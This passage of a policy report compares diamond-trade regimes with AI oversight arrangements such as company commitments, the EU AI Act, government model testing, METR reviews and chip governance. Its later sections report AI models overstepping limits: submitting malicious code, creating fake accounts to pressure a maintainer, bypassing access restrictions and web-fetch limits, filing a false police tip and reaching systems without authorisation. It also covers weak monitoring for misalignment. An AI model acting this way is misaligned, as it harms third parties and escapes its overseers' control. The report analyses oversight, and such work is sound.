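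| Cells compared | 2002–2005, from 2001 | 2002–2005, from 1997–2000 | 2010–2013, from 1997–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells | −5.5 | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| All except Angola and Sierra Leone | −2.8 | −1.0 | −2.7 |
| All except cells suited to industrial diamond mines | −4.4 | −3.8 | −5.4 |
| Only cells in the same country | −4.5 | −2.7 | −1.1 |
| All cells, using another conflict database | −5.1 | −3.4 | −5.3 |

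Outside Angola and Sierra Leone, then, diamond cells had only about one point less fighting in 2002–2005 than in the late 1990s, relative to other places. In these other countries, the yearly estimates show that the gap between diamond cells and the rest had widened between 1998 and 2001, so part of the later fall may have been a return to normal. The paper gives no margins of error for changes from 1997–2000. Its results are more favorable to the KP when the economists use deaths instead of battles. On that measure, 2001 looks much like the years before it, and there is still a fall outside the two countries, though the statistical evidence for it is weaker.

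Comparing cells only within the same country accounts better for peace agreements and peacekeepers, because these often affect a whole country at once, though perhaps not evenly. The rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone depended on diamond fields, so peace would probably have reduced fighting most in those areas, whatever brought it about. Peacekeepers may also have gone where the fighting had been worst, and the study has no data on where they were stationed. The within-country effect measured from the late 1990s is only about one point by 2010–2013, which makes it harder to call the reduction permanent.

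Gold provides another test because individual diggers mine it in much the same way as alluvial diamonds, but the KP does not cover it. If some general improvement had reduced fighting in Africa's small-scale mining areas, fighting should have fallen around gold as well. Binzel and colleagues find no such fall in the 4,405 cells suited to alluvial gold. This makes a general improvement unlikely, but it does not rule out a cause specific to the diamond wars, such as Savimbi's death. Gold cells also cover more than two-fifths of the map, including many places far from those wars.

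Finally, the study measures only battles between armed groups, so it would not count the killings at Marange, where police shot unarmed diggers. ACLED records violence against civilians separately, and the economists left it out because they were testing the KP against its own aim. A diamond field where soldiers were beating the diggers could therefore count as peaceful in their data.

Fighting in diamond areas clearly fell by a lot, and the gold test suggests that the fall was related to diamonds. The end of the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone probably explains most of it. The KP may have modestly reduced fighting elsewhere, but the estimates for other countries depend too much on the starting year to confirm this.

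### Other studies of conflict and trade

Earlier studies reached different conclusions. Binzel and colleagues describe a 2016 paper by the economist Ian Heffernan, who compared whole countries. For countries with alluvial diamonds, he built a "synthetic" comparison group, a weighted mix of other countries meant to show what would have happened without the KP. He found that the scheme reduced conflict. But few countries have such deposits, so the two wars that ended in 2002 could easily have affected his result too.

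A 2017 study by Nicolas Berman and three co-authors found no substantial effect from the KP. But it mainly covered industrial mines and relied on changes in mineral prices, which work poorly for diamonds because stones vary so much in quality. Its findings on other schemes were clearer. According to a summary Berman co-wrote (Aix-Marseille School of Economics, 2019), rising mineral prices led to less violence where more of the mining companies belonged to an industry association that promotes social responsibility. The same was true in countries that followed the rules of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, though only a few did.

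Cutting off armed groups' income can also backfire. Section 1502 of the United States' 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required companies to disclose whether their minerals came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours. Berman's summary cites research showing that the law did not make Congo safer and that some armed groups turned to looting local people instead. Other studies of the law disagree about whether violence rose or fell.

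Borsky and Leiter (2022), in *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, studied trade rather than fighting and found that countries trade more rough diamonds with each other when both belong to the KP. They also found that the scheme further reduces exports from countries with ongoing internal conflicts, as its founders wanted. But trade records leave out smuggled stones, so a fall in recorded exports can mean either that fewer diamonds are leaving a country or that more are being smuggled out.

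### What suspension did in the Central African Republic

The Central African Republic officially exported 365,917 carats of diamonds in 2012, the year before the KP suspended it, and 10,653 carats in 2016. By 2022, when exports from the south-west were legal again, official exports had recovered to 118,044 carats, less than a third of the pre-war level.

Miners kept digging, and many sold to smugglers. One expert told Beevor that before 2013 only 10 to 20 per cent of the country's diamonds left illegally. After the suspension, according to a former UN investigator, most illicit sellers took 10 to 20 per cent of their stones to the official export office and sold the rest across the border.

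Beevor attributes this partly to how diggers finance their work. They may search for months without finding anything, so they need a backer who buys food and equipment in return for a share of the stones. Licensed buying houses used to back them, but the war drove many Muslim buyers into Cameroon, and the suspension left the remaining ones with little to sell legally. Smugglers could offer diggers a better price because smugglers did not pay for the digging. Some miners switched to gold, which they could sell in any town.

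The rules for legal exports made matters worse. At first, parcels could wait one to three months for KP monitors to inspect them. From 2019, the monitors instead reviewed photographs after the parcels had left, but a former member of the monitoring team told Beevor that the photographs often arrived months late and were too blurred to use.

Smugglers also obtained genuine-looking papers for their stones. In Antwerp, Belgian authorities seized diamonds that had come through Dubai with a KP certificate naming the Democratic Republic of Congo as their origin. Investigators believed associates of Badica, a Central African buying house, had bought the stones in rebel areas. The UN sanctioned the company in 2015. IPIS says the KP stopped only a handful of shipments from Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic, while hundreds of thousands of carats got through.

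The war would have damaged the legal trade anyway, and nobody knows how much rebels would have earned without the suspension. They may have had to accept lower prices for their stones. Still, Beevor finds very little evidence that the KP disrupted the illicit trade, even though this was one of the few cases that fully met the KP's definition of conflict diamonds.

### What rising exports show

Supporters of the KP often point to Sierra Leone, whose official diamond exports rose from $26 million in 2001 to $126 million in 2004. The Democratic Republic of Congo had its best year ever for diamond exports in 2003. Smillie reports that several governments credited the KP with such gains.

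Peace alone would have raised Sierra Leone's exports, since diggers could return to the fields and buyers could reach them. The country may not have mined many more diamonds than before. UN investigators estimated the RUF's wartime diamond income at $25 million to $125 million a year, most of it from stones that left through Liberia. If such stones later left through the export office in Freetown, official exports would have risen sharply without any increase in mining.

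That would still be a gain, and Mitchell considers it the KP's main success, because certificates force the trade through a point where a government can tax it. Sierra Leone also limited the number of licensed exporters, which made them easier to supervise. Mitchell adds that a government able to control its borders well enough to collect the tax could collect it without certificates of origin.

Nina Engwicht's research on Sierra Leone suggests how the Kimberley Process could have helped despite weak enforcement. According to Binzel and colleagues' summary of her 2018 article, strictly applying the rules may matter less than whether a government can keep rebel diamonds out of the legal market, by formal or informal means. A local official who knows the dealers might do this without proper records. *Sociospatial geographies of civil war in Sierra Leone* also credits the scheme with stemming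 conflict diamonds there by restoring state regulation. But the war was already over, so neither argument shows that the scheme could stop a rebel army that still held the diamond fields.

Export growth can also mislead. In the Central African Republic, official exports rose elevenfold between 2016 and 2022, but Beevor found that smuggling remained far higher than before the suspension. To tell whether legal exports are replacing smuggling, researchers would need to know how much each country mines, which is hardest to measure where diggers work in river gravel.

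### An evaluation of forty initiatives

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 "multi-stakeholder initiatives", in which companies set standards together with campaign groups and sometimes governments. They include the Voluntary Principles, the Forest Stewardship Council and Fairtrade International, but not the KP. MSI Integrity, which began as a project at Harvard Law School, spent a decade studying such initiatives.

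It concluded that "this grand experiment has failed" as a way to protect people from abuse by companies, although the initiatives could be useful places to learn and build trust. Its findings include:

- Only 13 per cent of the initiatives that disclosed who governed them gave seats to the people their standards were meant to protect.
- Most did not require any unannounced inspections.
- Almost a third had no complaints procedure of their own.
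- Of the 27 that did have one, only seven published the outcomes of complaints.
- Only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effect on the people they were meant to protect in the previous five years.

Many initiatives presented their size as proof of success, for instance by reporting how many factories they had audited. MSI Integrity wants governments to treat the existence of an initiative as a sign that a law is missing, and to write that law.

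These findings are better evidence of how the initiatives were designed than of what they achieved. MSI Integrity interviewed hundreds of people and analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules, but judged the initiatives largely on what they published. It says it could not afford to measure the effects of all 40 on the ground. An initiative with poor rules might still prevent some abuse, and a lack of evidence that it works does not prove that it has failed. But after almost 30 years, it seems fair to expect initiatives that claim to protect people to have checked whether they do.

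One reply, in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs*, defends four initiatives. Its author accepts that they have fallen well short of perfect consistency, but argues that they have "highly developed accountability mechanisms" and fill gaps that governments have left. The author also urges them to study the report's criticisms and become more transparent. This is a reasonable objection to judging all 40 initiatives alike. However, the argument would be stronger with figures on what happened to the people who used the complaints procedures, since good design doesn't guarantee good results.

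### What evidence there is on the Voluntary Principles

There is much less evidence on the Voluntary Principles than on the Kimberley Process. MSI Integrity included them among the 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives it assessed, but its general findings do not establish whether guards or police at member companies' mines hurt fewer people. The companies' own reports and the studies at their sites do not establish this either.

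Berman's finding about the industry association is perhaps the closest statistical evidence, since it also concerns mining companies that voluntarily accept a standard. But it covers a different body, and companies that join may already be more careful than those that don't.

Researchers could apply Binzel and colleagues' method to mines whose owners joined the Voluntary Principles, using ACLED's records of violence against civilians rather than of battles. The main difficulty is that a company may join because of a scandal, when violence at its sites is unusually bad. Violence would then probably fall even if the company changed nothing, so the researchers would need several years of records from before it joined.

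## What AI companies have promised governments, and who checks

AI companies' promises to governments began much like the Voluntary Principles, whose founders launched their code without agreeing how to enforce it. The first large set of promises, made in 2023, came with no inspector and no penalty. Since then, the European Union has backed its code with a law, and the US government has begun testing models before release, partly under rules that it keeps secret. Outsiders still depend on what the companies choose to publish to learn about most of what happens inside them.

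### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (*red-teaming*) and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to label AI-generated images and sound, and to protect their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

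The White House created no way of checking. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to do it from outside:

1. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats.
2. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports.
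3. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple got four points, or 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and none met all three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average for this promise as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The company scores they describe add up to eight of a possible 48 points, which supports the lower figure.

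A company that scored zero on a promise may still have kept it. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, and a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to explain how. Some high scores are just as hard to interpret. Companies that make no images or sound received full marks for labelling them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The promise was only to protect children, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step.

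The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed the companies' behaviour. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent, but all had at least 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its existing practices fitted the promises better.

### What companies agreed in Seoul

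At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise was easier for outsiders to check. Each framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. If the company could not reduce them enough, it would not develop or release the model.

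Four more companies joined later. METR, a Californian non-profit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, all among the 20 signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so the Seoul commitments can account for at most nine of the 12.

Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. If the Kimberley Process worked this way, each exporting country would write its own definition of a conflict diamond. The commitments also don't provide for an inspector or a penalty.

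Later summits did little to fill these gaps. The Paris summit added no new safety commitments from the companies, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign its declaration. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve their testing in different languages, but neither promise covers what a company must do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

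American state law has gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each developer still writes its own framework, so a company that promises less has less to comply with. It can also change the framework later if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

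### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The company originally promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to do this unilaterally. Its main reason was that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which might make the world less safe.

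The diamond trade partly supports this argument. When De Beers stopped buying Angolan diamonds, smugglers found other buyers. One company's restraint may achieve little when other companies can take its place. But Anthropic's competitors were in the same position when it made the promise, and a promise to stop matters most when the company has a lot to lose by stopping.

The change is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic and the other companies agreed in Seoul. They promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not control, and they made no exception for competition. Anthropic could argue that its new policy still meets that promise in some other way, but no one has the job of deciding whether it does.

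Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, estimating how much danger its models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes changes to two of the policy's thresholds since the previous report, one for the automation of AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but Anthropic can redefine the limits on its own models without asking anyone, whereas the KP has never agreed on a new definition of conflict diamonds.

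### Europe's code and the law behind it

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act, which is binding. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to the makers of the most advanced models. Compliance is simpler for companies that sign, because the European Commission focuses on whether they follow the code. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they obey the law.

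About 26 companies were among the first to sign the European Commission's AI code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and MLex (2025) also lists Anthropic and xAI. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and said that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro reported.

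By refusing to sign, Meta lost the simpler way to comply, but it still has to obey the Act. Its position is closer to that of a diamond dealer in Antwerp, who must follow the KP's rules under European law, than to that of a mining company that stays out of the Voluntary Principles.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

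These powers are much stronger than those of the KP, whose teams need the consent of the country they inspect. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for new models since August 2026, but it has to wait until August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025. The delay matters less each month as companies replace their older models.

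European governments have been willing to postpone parts of the Act. An amendment delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The amendment did not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models. By December 2026 the AI Office had held its new powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how it would treat a large company that resisted.

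### Testing by the American and British governments

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The institute is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST planned to work with the British government's own institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Because of these agreements, Wang and colleagues gave only OpenAI and Anthropic the point for sharing information with the government.

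The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and renegotiated the agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past those safeguards.

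This inspection is more thorough than anything the Voluntary Principles Initiative does, because the testers examine the model itself, while the Initiative's members watch a slide presentation. But NIST describes the outcome as "voluntary product improvements", so the agreement does not require a company to act on a bad result.

The centre can also test some models without an agreement or any cooperation from the company. It has assessed DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, which Chinese companies released with *open weights*, meaning that anyone can download and run them. But the centre can't start testing these models until they are available to everyone else too.

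Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies give it. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, with the model's cyber safeguards turned off and its internet access deliberately left on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported the incident on 4 August and says no harm resulted.

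The institute published its account of the episode even though it embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic. KP review teams do not have comparable freedom, because their reports go only to other members. The episode also showed that testing an AI model can cause the kind of harm the testers are trying to measure, a danger that diamond inspectors do not face.

### The secret American framework

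President Trump added a second arrangement on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It deals mainly with models that could help people break into computer systems, and works as follows:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of a model's hacking abilities and a threshold for it.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold. These are "covered frontier models".
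3. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

The order describes the framework as voluntary and rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Officials completed the framework in August and discussed it at a meeting with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but did not publish it. Only participating companies receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the government announced no agreements after the meeting. The text was still secret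 on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Publishing the test itself could help attackers by giving them a detailed list of hacking tasks, and developers might train their models to pass it. Those risks do not explain why the rest of the framework, such as who is eligible to become a trusted partner, has to be secret. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that critics fear the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

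It is also unclear how voluntary the American arrangements are. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a Commerce Department directive that Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls "rare". The administration let the company restore access only after weeks of negotiations. The same month, OpenAI planned a limited release of its next model at the administration's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

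Soon afterwards, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the companies' lists of early-access partners would need government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

The KP is also a voluntary scheme that penalizes non-members, but its trade ban is a published rule that applies to all of them. An AI company considering refusing the American framework has to guess how the government would respond, and its competitors cannot tell whether they would be treated the same way.

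### What American testers can publish

The American centre has also been publishing less of its work. In June 2026 officials told it to pause its public reports on models while they put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The unit has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the unit's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), another version of the same Associated Press story, adds that the unit has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

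The unit evidently does still publish some of its methods and its work on a foreign competitor. Its page at NIST lists several recent publications, including one on the Chinese model GLM-5.3, which came out in August 2026, and draft guidance that is open for comment until February 2027. But it does not appear to publish its results for unreleased American models, which the public would need to judge whether the testing agreements work.

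### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR carries out some of the most detailed outside checks on frontier companies, though it has no legal powers and works by agreement with them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

METR then reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

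Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the limits of what its models could do, and much less on its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low mostly because the models are not yet capable enough, it could rise with the next model even if the company's safety work is just as good.

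The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains examples that the company left out of the public one. These examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public learned of this assessment only through the review, and still does not know what the examples were.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the text, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept their conclusions. Anthropic's conduct here speaks well of it, but a company with more to hide could use the same terms to suppress a review, and the public might never learn that the review had existed.

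The terms have varied from one assessment to the next:

| METR's assessment | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact |
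| Automated research section, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

The November terms are the best of the three for readers, who can at least learn whether something important is missing. Under those terms, the reviewers in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A company and an outside reviewer can evidently disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, and under the Seoul commitments the company decides.

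METR carried out the September assessment under an unpaid agreement, according to METR (2026). This avoids the problem small NGOs face in the Voluntary Principles when they depend on money from the companies they are supposed to watch. But METR still needs access, which the companies can refuse.

### Claude's actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken actions on real websites that nobody had intended, both in tests and during the company's own use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds. Claude had:

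- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form when it should not have
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to get past the limits on its own tool for fetching web pages

US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and described the real-world effects as minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

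More detail became public about one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little time. But Anthropic took two months to detect the incident and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If the tip had looked more convincing, detectives could have spent those two months investigating an innocent person.

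Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. That should prevent similar accidents in testing, but it does not affect customers who use Claude on the open web.

Anthropic had already learned that its own searches could miss serious incidents. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had set up the test environment incorrectly. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January.

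Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found no further cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The fourth case came to light before METR had inspected anything. The prospect of an outside review was enough to make the company recheck its own records, a benefit that critics of the Kimberley Process rarely mention when they complain about how little its visiting teams discover.

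In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed another failure that it had found itself. Its published framework includes filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on chats with contractors. The Next Web put the number of those chats at about 133 million.

Disclosures like these can make a company look worse than a competitor that searches less thoroughly or publishes less. Anthropic deserves some credit for them, and they aren't evidence that other companies have had fewer incidents. But the company still decides what to look for, which cases are serious and when to tell the people affected.

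### The arrangements compared

Only the European arrangement combines compulsory duties with an inspector who can enter without an invitation. The Kimberley Process has a severe penalty, but its participants struggle to agree on using it. Most of the AI arrangements have no written penalty.

| Arrangement | Membership | Definition of what it covers | Inspection | Publicity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
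| Kimberley Process | 60 participants, all governments except the EU; industry and civil society observe | Rough diamonds that finance rebels; any change needs consensus | Teams from other members, with the host's consent | Trade statistics are public, review reports are not | Suspension or expulsion from the legal trade, by consensus |
| Voluntary Principles | 10 governments, 33 companies and 26 NGOs in mid-2026 | How companies deal with guards, police and soldiers | Members question each other; the Board can investigate complaints | Some company reports; findings stay confidential | Expulsion, by 75 per cent of each group |
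| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Eight broadly worded promises | None | Whatever each company publishes | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Risk thresholds that each company sets | None | Published frameworks, 12 by METR's count in 2025 | None, though California can penalise large developers that break their own frameworks |
| EU AI Act and its code | All providers of general-purpose models in the EU; about 26 first signed the code | Duties set by law, with details in the code | The AI Office can demand documents and access to models | The code is public | Orders to reduce risks; fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |
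| US testing agreements | Five companies with announced agreements | National security risks | Government testers, often before release | Little on unreleased American models | None in the announced terms |
| US framework under the June 2026 order | Companies that choose to take part | Hacking abilities above a classified threshold | Security agencies, for up to 30 days | The framework is secret | None in the order, but the government separately blocked two models |
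| UK testing | Companies that choose to take part | Dangerous capabilities and behaviour | The AI Security Institute | Some results, including its own incident | None |
| Anthropic's risk reports | One company | Thresholds that the company sets and can change | METR, by agreement | A redacted report and METR's reviews | None in the policy |

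## Designing a shared regime for frontier AI

Governments have already tried most of the parts a shared regime for AI would need, from fines to testing before release, but no agreement combines them across borders. Like the diamond negotiators, governments that wanted such an agreement would have to choose what to control and forbid, how to make decisions, whom to admit, how to punish violations, and when to reconsider the rules.

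### Whether to copy the Kimberley Process

Bin Sulayem, who chaired the Kimberley Process in 2025, recommends it in *Indispensable integrity* as a model for cobalt, lithium and other minerals. In his view, certificates set a minimum standard that national law enforces, and companies can add stricter checks of their own. He accepts that consensus is slow but considers it necessary to get governments to join. He attributes the scheme's failure to cover violence by states to its mandate rather than its structure.

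IPIS and its partners argue the opposite in a paper to which a former US government lead on the KP contributed. They say the founders meant the 2003 scheme as a temporary compromise to be improved over time, but it stagnated. In their view, governments play down weaknesses to protect the value of their own certificates. A certificate is also either granted or refused, which leaves little room for gradual improvement. IPIS and its partners prefer "due diligence", in which each company must find and reduce the risks in its own supply chain, backed by regulation and independent audits.

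Bin Sulayem is right that law reaches firms that would never volunteer. But the decision rule is largely why the mandate has stayed narrow, so his distinction between mandate and structure is weak. Company-led due diligence, the alternative, also has weaknesses. In frontier safety frameworks, which are a form of it, each company chooses its own limits. An AI regime would probably need both a licence that companies cannot decline and independent audits of the companies.

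### Choosing between developers, data centres and chips

Few companies develop frontier models. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, and five have announced testing agreements with the US government. The original FRONTIER Act, an American bill of July 2026, based a developer's duties on its size, and one sponsor said it covered only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

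Investment is concentrated by country as well. Of the $87 billion in private AI investment across fifteen leading countries in 2022, the United States had $47.4 billion and China had $13.4 billion, according to figures reproduced in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). Treating each country as a firm gives a Herfindahl index of about 3,300, not far below the figure for diamond sellers in 2000. These numbers are four years old and measure spending, not capability, but they suggest that only a few governments would need to agree at first.

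Controlling the developers is not enough, because a trained model is a file. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights has an exact copy, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. De Beers could not recall a diamond it had sold, but the buyer could not copy it. *Compute*, the computing power used to train and run models, is easier to control. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips, and regulators can count the calculations.

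| | Rough diamonds | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they come from | Mines and river gravel | A few specialised factories | A training run, then copying |
| If someone takes one | The owner loses it | The owner loses it | The owner still has it |
| Crossing a border | In a pocket | As freight | Over the internet |
| Tracing | Almost impossible after mixing | Possible with a unique hardware number | Very hard once copies spread |

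Chips therefore suit a certificate system better than diamonds do. Trager and colleagues suggest a register of chip owners based on unique hardware numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking chips and key components from the factory onwards and checking buyers' identities.

A register still needs someone to count the chips, and one that relies on the seller's word has the same weakness as the diamond trade's system of warranties. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about the diversion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on his earlier statement that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips it shipped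 there.

Regulators could use data centres to connect chips to training. Trager and colleagues suggest licences for centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and for models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations. The two thresholds are fairly consistent, since 1,000 chips would take about 29 days to do 10²⁴ calculations if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100. A developer could stay below the first threshold by splitting the work between several smaller centres, so regulators would have to add up each customer's use across providers.

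Some of the tools already exist. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records as usable now. Software can identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power and network use, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Meters built into the chips would be harder to evade, but they would take an estimated five and a half to eight years to become widespread, including 18 months to four years of development. By then chip-making may be less concentrated, and Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers could introduce such controls is closing. De Beers similarly lost its authority over dealers as its share of sales fell.

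### Secret models and soldiers' models

The KP's definition covered the rebels of the 1990s but almost none of those who later did harm. A definition that covered only released AI models could become just as inadequate, because a company can use a dangerous model internally for months, including to build the next one. In September 2026, the American campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders asking for models to be examined before deployment "both internally and externally". Trager and colleagues would license development itself, since a model can escape its owner's control once it exists.

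Companies will object that they cannot know what a model can do before training it, and that early rules would slow harmless research. A compute threshold partly answers these objections, because small experiments fall below it and companies can know in advance when they need a licence.

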